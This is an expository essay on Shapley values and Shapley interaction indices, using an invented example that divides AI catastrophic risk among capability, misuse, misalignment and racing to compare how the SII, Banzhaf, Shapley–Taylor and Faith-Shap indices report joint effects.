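# Shapley interaction indices for reporting joint AI risk

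## What a single share per cause leaves out

The Shapley value is a rule for dividing a total among the parties that produced it together. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in his 1953 doctoral dissertation (Serrano, 2007, *Cooperative Games*). It comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players can obtain by acting jointly, but machine learning researchers also commonly use it to divide a model's prediction among the inputs (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2020, *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*). A Shapley interaction index extends the rule to combinations of factors by measuring how much more or less they do together than they would separately.

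Both tools could be used to report estimates of catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. Suppose some forecasters agree on how many percentage points higher the risk is than it would be in a safer world. Their readers will probably want to know how much of that difference comes from malicious users, how much from AI systems with the wrong goals, and so on. The Shapley value always gives each cause a single share, and the shares always add up to the difference. But many of these causes do their harm mainly in combination, and a list of single shares doesn't show that.

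### Four causes and a scenario table

Four causes are enough to show the problem. Capability (C) is how powerful existing AI systems are, which determines how much harm they can do. Misuse (M) is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, for example to build a biological weapon. Misalignment (A) is AI systems pursuing goals that humans did not intend. Racing (R) is competition among developers so intense that they put speed ahead of safety testing.

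All four causes appear in Grey and Segerie (2025), *The AI Risk Spectrum*, though not in a single list. Misuse and misalignment are two of their three main categories of risk (the third covers harms that emerge as AI spreads through society), while racing is an "amplifier" that makes every category worse. They warn that the categories are "not cleanly separable" and that most risks arise from several factors at once. Two of their examples each require three of the four causes. Racing makes it more likely that powerful capabilities reach malicious people before security measures are ready, and it leaves less time for the research that would catch misalignment.

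Forecasters must first fill in a scenario table with one risk estimate for every combination of causes. In each scenario, a cause is either present or at a stated reference level. For capability, that might be the level of some past year's systems. With four causes there are 2⁴ = 16 scenarios. The estimate for a combination S, written v(S), is the risk above that of the reference world, where every cause is at its reference level. So v(∅) = 0, where ∅ is the empty combination. If the risk were 1 percent in the reference world and 17 percent with all four causes present, the entry for all four would be 16 percentage points.

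Game theorists call this a characteristic function. The players are the causes, the coalitions are combinations of causes, and a coalition's worth is the risk that combination adds.

### The Shapley value and its axioms

Start in the reference world and introduce the causes one at a time, in a random order. Each time, note how far the risk rises. A cause's share, its Shapley value, is its average rise over all possible orders. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". As a formula, for cause i among n causes:

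share(i) = Σ [ s! (n − s − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every combination S that does not contain i, and s is the number of causes in S. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the causes in S come before i, and the second is the rise in risk when i is added to S. With four causes, the first bracket is 1/4 when S is empty, 1/12 for each single cause, 1/12 for each pair and 1/4 when S contains all three other causes. These weights add up to 1/4 for each size of S, so i is equally likely to come first, second, third or last.

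Averaging over orders may look like one arbitrary choice among many. The usual defence is that four requirements, the axioms, leave no other choice:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total risk above the reference world.
- Symmetry: two causes that add the same amount to every combination have equal shares.
- Dummy: a cause that adds nothing to any combination has a share of zero.
- Linearity: if one scenario table is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs, and multiplying a table by a number multiplies its shares by the same number.

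Shapley proved that exactly one rule satisfies all of these axioms. Serrano sees the least normative content in linearity (additivity in his list), a mathematical property that keeps the computation simple. He also reports a 1985 theorem by Young, which drops both linearity and the dummy axiom. Young instead required that a player's payoff depend only on that player's marginal contributions, and he arrived at the same rule. Linearity is still useful for risk estimates, because if two experts each fill in a table and someone averages the tables, the shares of the average table are the averages of the experts' shares.

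The original purpose of the axioms does not carry over so easily. Shapley wanted a fair division of a surplus, and Serrano summarises the normative idea as paying more to those who contribute more. Fairness in this sense does not apply to causes of risk such as racing or misalignment. For them, efficiency and symmetry are bookkeeping rules. Efficiency requires counting every point once, and symmetry requires not favouring one label over another. Both rules are reasonable for accounting, but they don't establish that each share describes something its cause does by itself.

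### Two causes, equal shares, different worlds

An example with two causes, i and j, shows what a single share per cause leaves out. In the joint world, neither cause adds any risk alone, but together they add 10 points. In the separate world, each adds 5 points alone, and together they add 10. In the redundant world, each adds 10 points alone, and together they still add 10.

| | Joint world | Separate world | Redundant world |
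|---|---|---|---|
| v(i) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| v(j) | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| v(ij) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of i | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Share of j | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅) | 10 | 0 | −10 |

In the joint world, cause i adds 0 if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 5. In the separate world, it adds 5 in either order, so its share is also 5. A reader who has only the shares cannot tell which world the forecasters had in mind, even though the causes add risk only in combination in the joint world and independently in the separate one.

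Changing the averaging rule would not recover the lost information. The two causes are interchangeable in all three worlds, so symmetry requires equal shares, and efficiency requires the shares to sum to 10. Each cause therefore gets 5 in every world. Any rule that satisfies both axioms will lose the differences between the worlds, because the format allows only one number per cause.

The loss is of the same kind when the causes are unequal. For two causes, the formula reduces three values to two shares, with share(i) = [v(ij) + v(i) − v(j)] / 2. If v(i) and v(j) rise by the same amount while v(ij) stays fixed, neither share changes.

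### Second differences and dividends

The last row of the table above holds the missing number. It is the second difference:

v(ij) − v(i) − v(j) + v(∅)

Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, explain the interaction between causes i and j as what j adds when i is present, minus what j adds when i is absent. The result is zero when i doesn't change j's effect. A positive value means synergy, where the causes do more together than the sum of their separate effects. A negative value means redundancy.

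When there are other causes around, the same comparison works against any background T, a combination that contains neither i nor j:

v(T ∪ ij) − v(T ∪ i) − v(T ∪ j) + v(T)

The answer can change with T. Two causes may not interact at all until a third is present, and then interact strongly.

Dividends keep track of this. John Harsanyi introduced them in 1959, and Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, shows how to build them up from the smallest combinations. The dividend d(S) is whatever remains of v(S) after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller combinations inside S:

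- d(i) = v(i)
- d(ij) = v(ij) − v(i) − v(j)
- d(ijk) = v(ijk) − v(ij) − v(ik) − v(jk) + v(i) + v(j) + v(k)

Larger combinations follow the same pattern of alternating signs. A dividend is the part of the risk that appears only when every cause in that particular combination is present. For a pair, it equals the second difference with no other cause present. A dividend can be negative, as for the pair in the redundant world, where d(i) = d(j) = 10 and d(ij) = −10.

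Adding up the dividends rebuilds the scenario table, since v(S) is the sum of the dividends of S and of every combination inside S. Grabisch and colleagues, who use the name Möbius transform from combinatorics, stress that the conversion is unambiguous in both directions. A full list of dividends therefore holds the same information as the table, but shows the joint parts explicitly.

Dividends also make the shares quick to compute. Harsanyi showed that dividing each dividend equally among the members of its combination, then adding up what each member gets, gives the Shapley value. In the joint world, this splits the single joint dividend of 10 into 5 for each cause. The separate world has no joint dividend to split, so each cause's share is its own dividend.

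### The running example

The following numbers are invented to make the arithmetic concrete and are not estimates of AI risk. In percentage points, the dividends are 1 for M, 4 for CM, 3 for CA, 6 for CAR, 2 for CMR and 0 for all others.

The story behind them is simple enough. Malicious people do a little extra harm with reference-level systems (M) and considerably more with capable ones (CM). Capable misaligned systems are dangerous even without a race (CA), and a race makes them much more so by weakening the work that would catch the problem (CAR). Racing also puts capable systems in malicious hands sooner (CMR). The full scenario table follows from adding up dividends:

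| Causes present | v(S) | Dividends inside S |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | none |
| C | 0 | none |
| M | 1 | M 1 |
| A | 0 | none |
| R | 0 | none |
| C, M | 5 | M 1, CM 4 |
| C, A | 3 | CA 3 |
| C, R | 0 | none |
| M, A | 1 | M 1 |
| M, R | 1 | M 1 |
| A, R | 0 | none |
| C, M, A | 8 | M 1, CM 4, CA 3 |
| C, M, R | 7 | M 1, CM 4, CMR 2 |
| C, A, R | 9 | CA 3, CAR 6 |
| M, A, R | 1 | M 1 |
| C, M, A, R | 16 | M 1, CM 4, CA 3, CAR 6, CMR 2 |

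Real forecasters would instead estimate the middle column and derive the dividends from it. For instance, the dividend for the triple CAR is 9 − 3 − 0 − 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 6.

Dividing each dividend equally among its members gives the shares:

| Cause | M 1 | CM 4 | CA 3 | CAR 6 | CMR 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | – | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.67 | 6.17 |
| Misuse | 1 | 2 | – | – | 0.67 | 3.67 |
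| Misalignment | – | – | 1.5 | 2 | – | 3.50 |
| Racing | – | – | – | 2 | 0.67 | 2.67 |

Before rounding, the shares sum to 16. The random-order formula gives the same shares. Racing, for example, adds 2 points to CM, 6 to CA, 8 to CMA and nothing to the other five combinations it could join. The weights for CM, CA and CMA are 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, so racing's share is 2/12 + 6/12 + 8/4 = 2.67.

Racing's share of 2.67 points is an average of many zeros and a few large numbers, and racing doesn't add 2.67 points in any scenario in the table. A reader who sees only that share can't tell the example from a case in which each of the four causes always adds its own share, regardless of the others, because the shares and the total of 16 would be the same. In the example, however, racing and misalignment both add nothing while capability stays at its reference level.

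Of the 16 points, only misuse's 1 point belongs to a single cause. The other 15 are joint, and they are divided equally because of the symmetry axiom. Nothing in the scenario table establishes that capability accounts for a third of CAR. Dehez describes the Harsanyi set, which contains every result one can reach by dividing the dividends differently. In the running example, racing could get anything from 0 to 8 points, misalignment 0 to 9, misuse 1 to 7 and capability 0 to 15. All of these divisions are efficient. The Shapley shares are the even-handed choice among them, but printing 6.17 to two decimal places makes that choice look like a measurement.

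Publishing all the dividends would fill in what the single shares leave out, and in this tidy example that takes only five lines. But four causes can have 15 nonzero dividends and ten causes can have 1,023, and few readers will study a list that long. As a compromise, interaction indices condense the list into terms for single causes and small combinations, but this requires further choices. For example, the second difference for misalignment and racing is 0 when capability is at its reference level and 6 when it is present, so a single "race–misalignment" number depends on how one weighs those two backgrounds.

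The value of the joint terms depends on whether reporting them is more honest than folding them into single shares, and on whether they help people decide what to do more than the shares would.

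## The Shapley interaction index of Grabisch and Roubens

The Shapley interaction index (SII) of a pair is the average of its second differences over every background, weighted as in the Shapley value.

### From Owen's co-value to the 1999 axioms

The idea is older than the index. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended games from players who are either in or out to players who are partly in. One can read "partly in" as a probability. Let c, m, a and r be the probabilities that capability, misuse, misalignment and racing are present, and suppose for now that they are independent. The expected risk in the running example is then

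m + 4cm + 3ca + 6car + 2cmr

The coefficients are the dividends, and setting every letter to 0 or 1 gives back the entries of the scenario table. The terms that contain both c and r sum to cr(6a + 2m), where 6a + 2m is the second difference for capability and racing. It equals 0 with neither other cause present, 6 with misalignment alone, 2 with misuse alone and 8 with both.

Owen averaged second differences like this one over all the backgrounds and called the result the "co-value" of the two players, as Marichal and Mathonet (2010) recount in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*. Murofushi and Soneda independently arrived at the same formula in 1993. They worked in multicriteria decision making, which studies how to combine an option's scores on several criteria that may overlap or reinforce one another. In 1997 Michel Grabisch extended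 their index from pairs to combinations of any size.

Grabisch and Roubens published the axioms in 1999, in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*. They began by objecting that a player's value is only an average and doesn't explain why it is large or small. They thought interaction had "never been considered in cooperative game theory", but Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal, in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*, later credited Owen with what was probably the first attempt to consider it.

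### Averaging the second differences

For a pair of causes i and j among n causes, the formula is:

SII(ij) = Σ [ t! (n − t − 2)! / (n − 1)! ] × [ v(T ∪ ij) − v(T ∪ i) − v(T ∪ j) + v(T) ]

The sum runs over every background T that contains neither i nor j, and t is the number of causes in T. The second bracket is the second difference in that background, and the first is its weight. Capability and racing have four possible backgrounds:

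| Also present | Second difference for C and R | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| A | 9 − 3 − 0 + 0 = 6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| M | 7 − 5 − 1 + 1 = 2 | 1/6 | 0.33 |
| M and A | 16 − 8 − 1 + 1 = 8 | 1/3 | 2.67 |

The products add up to 4, so SII(CR) = 4.

Grabisch and colleagues read each weight as the probability that the pair joins a particular background, when all background sizes are equally likely and so are all backgrounds of the same size. The possible sizes here are 0, 1 and 2, so each size has probability 1/3, and the two backgrounds of size 1 have probability 1/6 each. A quick way to do the sum by hand is therefore to average within each size and then across sizes. For capability and racing, the averages by size are 0, 4 and 8, and their mean is 4.

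The same steps for all six pairs give:

| Pair | Neither other cause | One other cause | Both other causes | SII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C and M | 4 | 4 with A, 6 with R | 6 | 5 |
| C and A | 3 | 3 with M, 9 with R | 9 | 6 |
| C and R | 0 | 6 with A, 2 with M | 8 | 4 |
| A and R | 0 | 6 with C, 0 with M | 6 | 3 |
| M and R | 0 | 2 with C, 0 with A | 2 | 1 |
| M and A | 0 | 0 with C, 0 with R | 0 | 0 |

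The SII ranks the pairs differently from the dividends. Capability and misuse have the largest pair dividend, 4 against 3 for capability and misalignment, but the SII puts capability and misalignment first because racing triples that pair's second difference. Two of the four pairs with a dividend of zero, CR and AR, have sizeable SII values.

Someone who already has the dividends can compute the SII without the second differences. Grabisch proved that the SII of a combination S is the sum of d(T)/(t − s + 1) over every combination T that contains S, where s and t are the numbers of causes in S and T. S's own dividend counts in full, the dividend of a combination with one extra cause counts half, that of a combination with two extra causes counts a third, and so on. For capability and racing, the SII is 0 + 6/2 + 2/2 = 4.

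The index also covers combinations of other sizes. For a single cause, it is the cause's share. For three causes, it uses the third difference instead of the second, which measures how much adding one cause changes the second difference of the other two. The result is the same whichever cause is added last. Capability raises the second difference of racing and misalignment from 0 to 6, and racing raises that of capability and misalignment from 3 to 9, so the third difference is 6 in both cases. In the example, the triple terms are 6 for CAR, 2 for CMR and 0 for the other two triples.

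Fujimoto and colleagues point out that a zero for a triple rules out only a simultaneous interaction among all three members. For example, the term for capability, misuse and misalignment is 0, although capability interacts strongly with each of the other two.

### Fusing the pair into one player

Dhamdhere and colleagues give another, more visual explanation of the weights in a footnote. They merge capability and racing into one player, which leaves three: the merged pair, misuse and misalignment. The three arrive in random order, and the index is the average over all orders of the second difference of C and R, given the players that arrived before the pair. The pair comes first in two of the six possible orders, second after misuse in one, second after misalignment in one, and last in two, which gives the weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3.

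The quantity to record when the fused pair arrives is the second difference, not the total rise in risk. The average total rise is the Shapley value of the fused player, which here is 7.5 points. It includes what capability adds without racing, such as the 4 points it adds together with misuse. Only 4 of the 7.5 points are interaction in the SII's sense.

### The axioms

Grabisch and Roubens wanted a short list of requirements that only one formula for interactions can meet, like the list Shapley had for single players. I(S; v) denotes the interaction of the causes in S under the scenario table v.

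- Linearity: I(S; v + w) = I(S; v) + I(S; w), and I(S; kv) = k × I(S; v) for any number k. Averaging two experts' tables therefore averages their interaction terms.
- Dummy: if cause i adds the same amount, v(i), to every combination, then I(i; v) = v(i), and I(S ∪ i; v) = 0 for every non-empty S without i. A cause that never depends on the others has no interactions.
- Symmetry: I(πS; πv) = I(S; v) for every relabelling π of the causes. New names don't change the numbers.
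- Recursion: for any j in S, where S has at least two members, I(S; v) = I(S \ j; v with j always present) − I(S \ j; v with j absent).

In the recursive axiom, S \ j is S without j. "Always present" means that every scenario in the table includes j and the table lists only the risk above v(j).

Each axiom narrows the choice of index. Under linearity, an interaction term must be a weighted sum of entries in the scenario table. The dummy axiom requires the weights to cancel whenever one member of S is a dummy, and only second differences (or third differences, for triples) have this property. With symmetry, a weight can depend only on how many causes are in S and how many are in the background. Many weightings still satisfy these three axioms. The recursive axiom treats a pair as one fused player, so the weights for a pair among four players must equal the weights for a single player among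 three. If the terms for single causes are also Shapley values, the SII is the only index left.

Racing and misalignment illustrate the recursive axiom. If racing is always present, misalignment's share of the risk that the remaining three causes add is 4.5 points. If racing is always absent, misalignment's share is 1.5 points. SII(AR) is the difference, 3 points. Swapping the two causes gives the same answer, since racing's share is 3.67 points if misalignment is always present and 0.67 points if it is always absent.

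So a race–misalignment term of 3 means that misalignment's share is 3 points higher in a world with racing than in one without. This figure averages over whether capability and misuse are present. A reader who takes capable AI systems as given would want the second difference with capability present, which is 6 in this example, with or without misuse.

*Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Owen value* (Casajus and Tido Takeng, 2021) studies a similar but distinct question, how one player's departure affects another player's payoff. Misalignment's share is 3.5 in the full example and 1.5 without racing, so removing racing lowers that share by 2 points, rather than the 3 given by the recursive axiom. The results differ because racing is assigned part of the joint risk in the full example, where it is one of the causes dividing the total, but is assigned nothing in the recursive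 axiom, where it is permanently present.

Grabisch and Roubens gave a second version of the recursive axiom and proved it equivalent to the first, given the other three axioms. For a pair, this version defines the interaction as the fused player's value minus each member's value when the other is absent. For racing and misalignment, that is 5.17 − 0.67 − 1.5 = 3.

Linearity, dummy and symmetry closely resemble Shapley's axioms, so forecasters who accept his will probably accept these. It is harder to argue that anyone would want the recursive axiom before seeing the formula. Fujimoto and colleagues call it technical and "tailor-made", and they replaced it with a consistency requirement for partnerships, groups whose members have no effect until the whole group is present. They still arrived at the SII, so the index seems less dependent on one convenient assumption.

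The recursive approach also works for causes that come in degrees. Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2018), in *An interaction index for multichoice games*, used it to build an index for players who can take part at several levels. Such an index would suit capability better than one that treats it as either present or absent, though forecasters would have to fill in a much larger table.

### The Banzhaf version and other weights

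The main alternative to these weights is to weight every background equally, as in the Banzhaf interaction index, which Marc Roubens introduced in 1996. This index extends the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf proposed in 1965 in a study of weighted voting, in the same way that the SII extends the Shapley value. Grabisch and Roubens showed that their axioms lead to the Banzhaf interaction index if the terms for single causes are Banzhaf values.

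For capability and racing, the Banzhaf index is (0 + 6 + 2 + 8)/4 = 4, the same as the SII. The two indices agree on all six pairs in the running example because they can differ for a pair only when a dividend involves at least four causes, and the example has none. The indices differ for single causes. The Banzhaf values are 5.5 for capability, 3.5 for misuse, 3 for misalignment and 2 for racing, which sum to 14 instead of 16.

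The choice of weights matters more when there are more causes. Among ten causes, a pair has 256 possible backgrounds. The Banzhaf index gives the background with all eight other causes a weight of 1/256, while the SII gives it 1/9. If forecasters think the real world is close to the full scenario, the Banzhaf index mostly averages over worlds they don't expect. The SII has a milder form of the same problem, since it also gives a weight of 1/9 to the background with no other causes.

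Fujimoto and colleagues describe a whole family of indices that differ only in their weights, and the four second differences of capability and racing show how far apart they can be:

| Index | Weight with neither | With A | With M | With both | Term for C and R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SII | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 4 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 4 |
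| Chaining | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 5.33 |
| External | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |

Marichal and Roubens's chaining index gives the Shapley value for single causes, as the SII does, so the single-cause shares don't determine the pair terms. The external index uses only the case where every other cause is present.

Marichal and Mathonet doubt that any one index suits every practical situation. They generalise the Banzhaf index so that each player has its own probability of being present. In the running example, we would put the forecasters' probabilities into 6a + 2m. If misuse were certain and misalignment had a probability of 20 percent, the term for capability and racing would be 6 × 0.2 + 2 × 1 = 3.2. This has the advantage of using forecasters' beliefs about the backgrounds, but it assumes that the causes occur independently, which is doubtful for causes that make one another more likely.

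### Why the pair terms add up to 19

The six pair terms in the running example sum to 19, although the total risk is 16 points. Adding the four shares brings the sum to 35. Reading the pair terms as parts of the total is therefore misleading.

Of the 16 points, 1 belongs to misuse alone, 7 are pair dividends and 8 are triple dividends. The pair terms count each pair dividend once. A triple contains three pairs, and the index adds half the triple's dividend to each, so the 8 points are counted one and a half times, as 12. The pair terms therefore sum to 7 + 12 = 19. The overcount grows with the size of the combination, and a dividend shared by four causes would be counted twice.

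One can force everything to add up by subtracting half of each pair term from the share of each member. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this a natural way to define main effects, the parts that belong to single causes:

| Cause | Share | Half of its pair terms | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 6.17 | 7.5 | −1.33 |
| Misuse | 3.67 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment | 3.50 | 4.5 | −1 |
| Racing | 2.67 | 4 | −1.33 |

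The main effects sum to −3, which gives the correct total of −3 + 19 = 16. However, three of the four causes now appear to reduce risk, even though adding a cause never lowers the risk in any combination in the scenario table. The minus signs come from the triples. Each member of CAR receives 6/3 = 2 points from that triple in its share, then loses half of each of two pair terms. Each pair term contains 3 points from the same triple, so the member gains 2 of the triple's points and loses 3.

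Dhamdhere and colleagues make the same criticism with a simpler function. Three features each add 1, and all three together add a further c. They would expect main effects of 1 each and a total interaction of c. The SII gives each pair c/2, so the pair terms sum to 3c/2. Each feature's share is 1 + c/3, and subtracting half the sum of its two pair terms leaves a main effect of 1 − c/6, which is negative when c is larger than 6. (Their paper prints 1 − c/3, but then the terms would not sum to the total of 3 + c.) They note that no simple correction exists, because the inflation grows with the size of the combination. For a function that is nonzero only when all n features are present, the pair terms sum to n/2 times the total.

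A defender of the SII can reply that it measures how strongly causes interact on average and is not meant to divide a total. The axioms of Grabisch and Roubens require efficiency only of the shares of single causes, which already sum to 16. The pair terms describe interactions within the same 16 points and are not further shares of them. The sum of 19 therefore has no meaning in this framework, and neither do the main effects obtained by subtracting its parts. Dhamdhere and colleagues partly concede this when they suggest that the inflation may arise because the index "was not designed to satisfy efficiency".

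This defence of the index seems right, but readers are likely to add the pair terms to the shares if a table lists one under the other, both in percentage points. A report that uses the SII should keep the two lists apart, state that only the shares add up, and leave out main effects calculated by subtraction. Forecasters who want single-cause and pair terms that sum to 16 need an index that satisfies the efficiency axiom.

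### The majority function

Dhamdhere and colleagues' other example is a majority vote. With three players, the function is 1 if at least two are present and 0 otherwise. A pair can win and a single player can't, so one would expect every pair to interact. But the SII of every pair is zero and the term for the triple is −2, which they find unintuitive. As more players are added, the sum of all the terms grows in magnitude without limit and keeps changing sign, although the total to be explained is always 1.

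An AI system with three safeguards, where a disaster happens if at least two fail, shows where the zeros come from. The players are the failures. If the third safeguard holds, the first two failures cause the disaster together but not alone, so their second difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If the third has already failed, either of the first two failures is enough and the other adds nothing, so the second difference is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The two failures are synergistic in the first background and redundant in the second, and the SII weights the two backgrounds equally, so the values cancel to zero.

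Marichal and Mathonet use the same game to show how the interaction between two players depends on the third. If the third player is present with probability p, the interaction of the other two is 1 − 2p, which is zero only at p = 1/2. In the safeguard example, the interaction is 0.8 if the third safeguard has a 10 percent chance of failing and −0.8 if it has a 90 percent chance.

Each of the three pairs has a dividend of 1, so the pairs alone would give a disaster of size 3 when all three safeguards fail. The actual size is 1, so the triple's dividend is −2. Any full list of dividends for this game includes that −2.

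The objection is still a strong one against a report of order 2, which stops at pairs. Its readers would see three zeros and conclude that the safeguards fail independently of one another, which is badly wrong. Saying that the index is an average explains the zeros but doesn't warn readers about them. In the running example, the term for misuse and misalignment is also zero, but it is zero in every background.

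An easy remedy is to report the smallest and largest second differences next to each average. Misuse and misalignment would then be reported as 0 (0 to 0), each pair of safeguards as 0 (−1 to 1), and capability and racing as 4 (0 to 8).

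## Indices that divide the whole risk among causes and combinations

The Shapley–Taylor index, Faith-Shap and k-SII all produce terms for single causes and small combinations that add up to the total risk, unlike the shares and pair terms of the SII. All three assign the dividend of any combination small enough for the report to list to that combination, but they differ in how they assign the dividends of larger combinations. In the running example, a report of order 2 has no line for triples, so the triples' 8 points must be assigned to single causes, pairs or both.

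Efficiency requires an index's terms to sum to the total risk, but it doesn't determine how much of that total goes to each cause or combination. An index that gave each cause its Shapley share and every pair zero would satisfy efficiency, linearity, symmetry and dummy, but readers would learn nothing about interactions from it. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) point out in *Faith-Shap* that these four axioms single out one rule for individual causes but allow many rules for combinations. Each of the three indices therefore needs a further requirement to single it out.

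### The Shapley–Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed the Shapley–Taylor index (STI) as an efficient alternative to the SII. Forecasters first choose the order k, the size of the largest combination they will list. The term for any combination smaller than k is its dividend. At order 2, the term for a single cause is therefore v(i), the risk it adds by itself to the reference world. In the scenario table, this is 1 for misuse and 0 for capability, misalignment and racing.

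The terms of size k are averages. Introduce the causes in a random order, as for the Shapley value. For capability and racing, stop just before whichever of the two arrives first, and take their second difference against the causes that are already there. In the order M, A, R, C, misuse and misalignment are there, so the second difference is 8. In the order C, A, M, R, no cause is there yet, so it is 0. The term is the average over all 24 orders. As a formula for pairs:

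STI(ij) = (2/n) Σ [ 1 / (n − 1 choose t) ] × [ v(T ∪ ij) − v(T ∪ i) − v(T ∪ j) + v(T) ]

As in the SII, the sum runs over every background T that contains neither i nor j, and t is the number of causes in T. For order 3, 3/n replaces 2/n and third differences replace second differences. For order 1, the formula reduces to the Shapley value.

Only the weights distinguish this formula from the SII:

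| Also present | Second difference for C and R | SII weight | STI weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A | 6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| M | 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| M and A | 8 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Term for C and R | | 4 | 2.67 |

The SII places the two causes in a random ordering as a single unit, while the STI places them separately and takes the causes before the earlier one as the background. One of the two is often near the start of the ordering, so the STI gives small backgrounds more weight. The difference grows with the number of causes. With ten causes, the STI gives the empty background a weight of 1/5 and the full background 1/45, while the SII gives each 1/9. The STI is therefore even less suitable than the SII for forecasters who expect something close to the full scenario.

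A single order shows why the terms add up. In the order M, A, R, C, the 6 points of the triple CAR go to the last two of its members to arrive, racing and capability. The 2 points of CMR go to the same pair, so that pair's second difference is 8. The 4 points of CM, the 3 of CA and the 1 of M stay with those terms, for a total of 16. Every order assigns every point exactly once, so the averages also sum to 16.

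Each pair in a triple arrives last in a third of the orders, so it receives a third of the triple's dividend. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* gives the general rule, which divides a larger combination's dividend equally among its subsets of size k.

 That 2023 paper writes the Shapley value and the SII as weighted sums of dividends too, which makes the three easy to compare. At order 2, the running example gives:

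| Term | Own dividend | From CAR 6 | From CMR 2 | STI, order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| C, A and R | 0 each | – | – | 0 each |
| CM | 4 | – | 0.67 | 4.67 |
| CA | 3 | 2 | – | 5 |
| CR | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 2.67 |
| AR | 0 | 2 | – | 2 |
| MR | 0 | – | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| MA | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Sum | 8 | 6 | 2 | 16 |

At order 3, each triple has its own line. No dividend in the example involves all four causes, so the index returns only the five dividends.

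The term for misalignment and racing (AR) is therefore 2 at order 2 and 0 at order 3, although the scenario table is the same. In this example, racing and misalignment act together only in a triple with capability. The order 2 report has no term for that triple, so a third of its value appears under AR. The 2 points don't measure what racing and misalignment do on their own, since v(AR) is 0. Forecasters should always state the order and note that the terms for the largest combinations reported include their share of any larger combination.

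Single-cause terms change just as sharply between orders 1 and 2. The misuse term falls from its share of 3.67 to 1, and the capability term from 6.17 to 0. They stay the same at higher orders, because a term below the chosen order is always a dividend.

Dhamdhere and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied the index to a model that scores film reviews as positive or negative. In a review that begins "A crisp psychological drama", the word "A" has almost no effect by itself, but its interaction with "crisp" accounts for 48 percent of the total change in the score, apparently because the model gives "crisp" more weight at the start of a review.

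### The five axioms

The STI is the only index that satisfies five axioms: linearity, dummy, symmetry, efficiency and interaction distribution. The first three are the same as for the SII. Efficiency now requires all the terms in the report, up to size k, to add up to the total risk above the reference world. Interaction distribution replaces the recursive axiom of Grabisch and Roubens.

The interaction distribution axiom applies to scenario tables with a single dividend, where the risk is zero until every cause in some combination T is present. It requires a report of order k to assign zero to every smaller combination inside T that has fewer than k members. A report of order 2 therefore cannot credit any single cause with risk that needs two or more causes, and a report of order 3 cannot credit any pair with risk that needs three or more.

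These axioms leave only one index. Every scenario table is a sum of tables with a single dividend, so linearity reduces the proof to those. For example, suppose CAR adds 6 to the risk, nothing else adds any, and the index has order 2. Misuse is a dummy, so every term that includes it is zero. Interaction distribution sets the single terms for C, A and R to zero. Efficiency requires the pairs CA, CR and AR to sum to 6, and symmetry requires them to be equal, so each is 2.

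The interaction distribution axiom largely determines how the index divides the risk, and it is less obviously desirable than efficiency. It allows a triple's risk to be moved down to pairs but not to single causes. Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the terms of size k "reductive", since they contain more than interactions of that size. They add that a higher order reduces the problem but makes the report longer.

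### The link to the Taylor series

A Taylor series approximates a function by using its derivatives at one point. Here the function is the expected risk from Owen's extension, with the same probability p for every cause. In the running example, it is

p + 7p² + 8p³

where the coefficients are the dividends added up by size. The expected risk rises from 0 at p = 0 to 16 at p = 1.

Expanding this function around p = 0 and stopping after the first derivative gives a slope of 1 at zero and a remainder of 15. Dhamdhere and colleagues proved that, at order 2, the slope is the sum of the single terms and the remainder is the sum of the pair terms. At order 3, the expansion also includes the second-derivative term, giving 1 for single causes, 7 for pairs and a remainder of 8 for triples.

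The remainder is an integral. It makes a pair's term the weighted average of the pair's expected second difference over all values of p between 0 and 1. The weight is 2(1 − p), which is largest where causes are rare and falls to zero where they are certain. For capability and racing, the expected second difference is 6p + 2p = 8p. The mean of p under these weights is 1/3, so the term is 8/3, or about 2.67. Grabisch and colleagues showed that the SII takes the same average with equal weights, so the mean of p is 1/2 and the term is 4.

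### Faith-Shap and the best fit to the scenario table

Tsai and colleagues began with a different property of the Shapley value. Suppose we predict every entry in the scenario table by adding up one number per cause. The predictions must be exact for the reference world and the full scenario, and as close as possible elsewhere. With suitable weights on the scenarios, the Shapley shares are the best numbers to use.

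Faith-Shap, short for Faithful Shapley Interaction index, extends this to combinations. It consists of the terms I(T), for combinations of up to k causes, that minimise

Σ w(S) × [ v(S) − Σ I(T) ]²

The outer sum runs over the scenarios S, and the inner sum adds every listed term whose causes are all present in S. For n causes, a scenario with s of them present has the weight

w(S) = (n − 1) / [ (n choose s) × s × (n − s) ]

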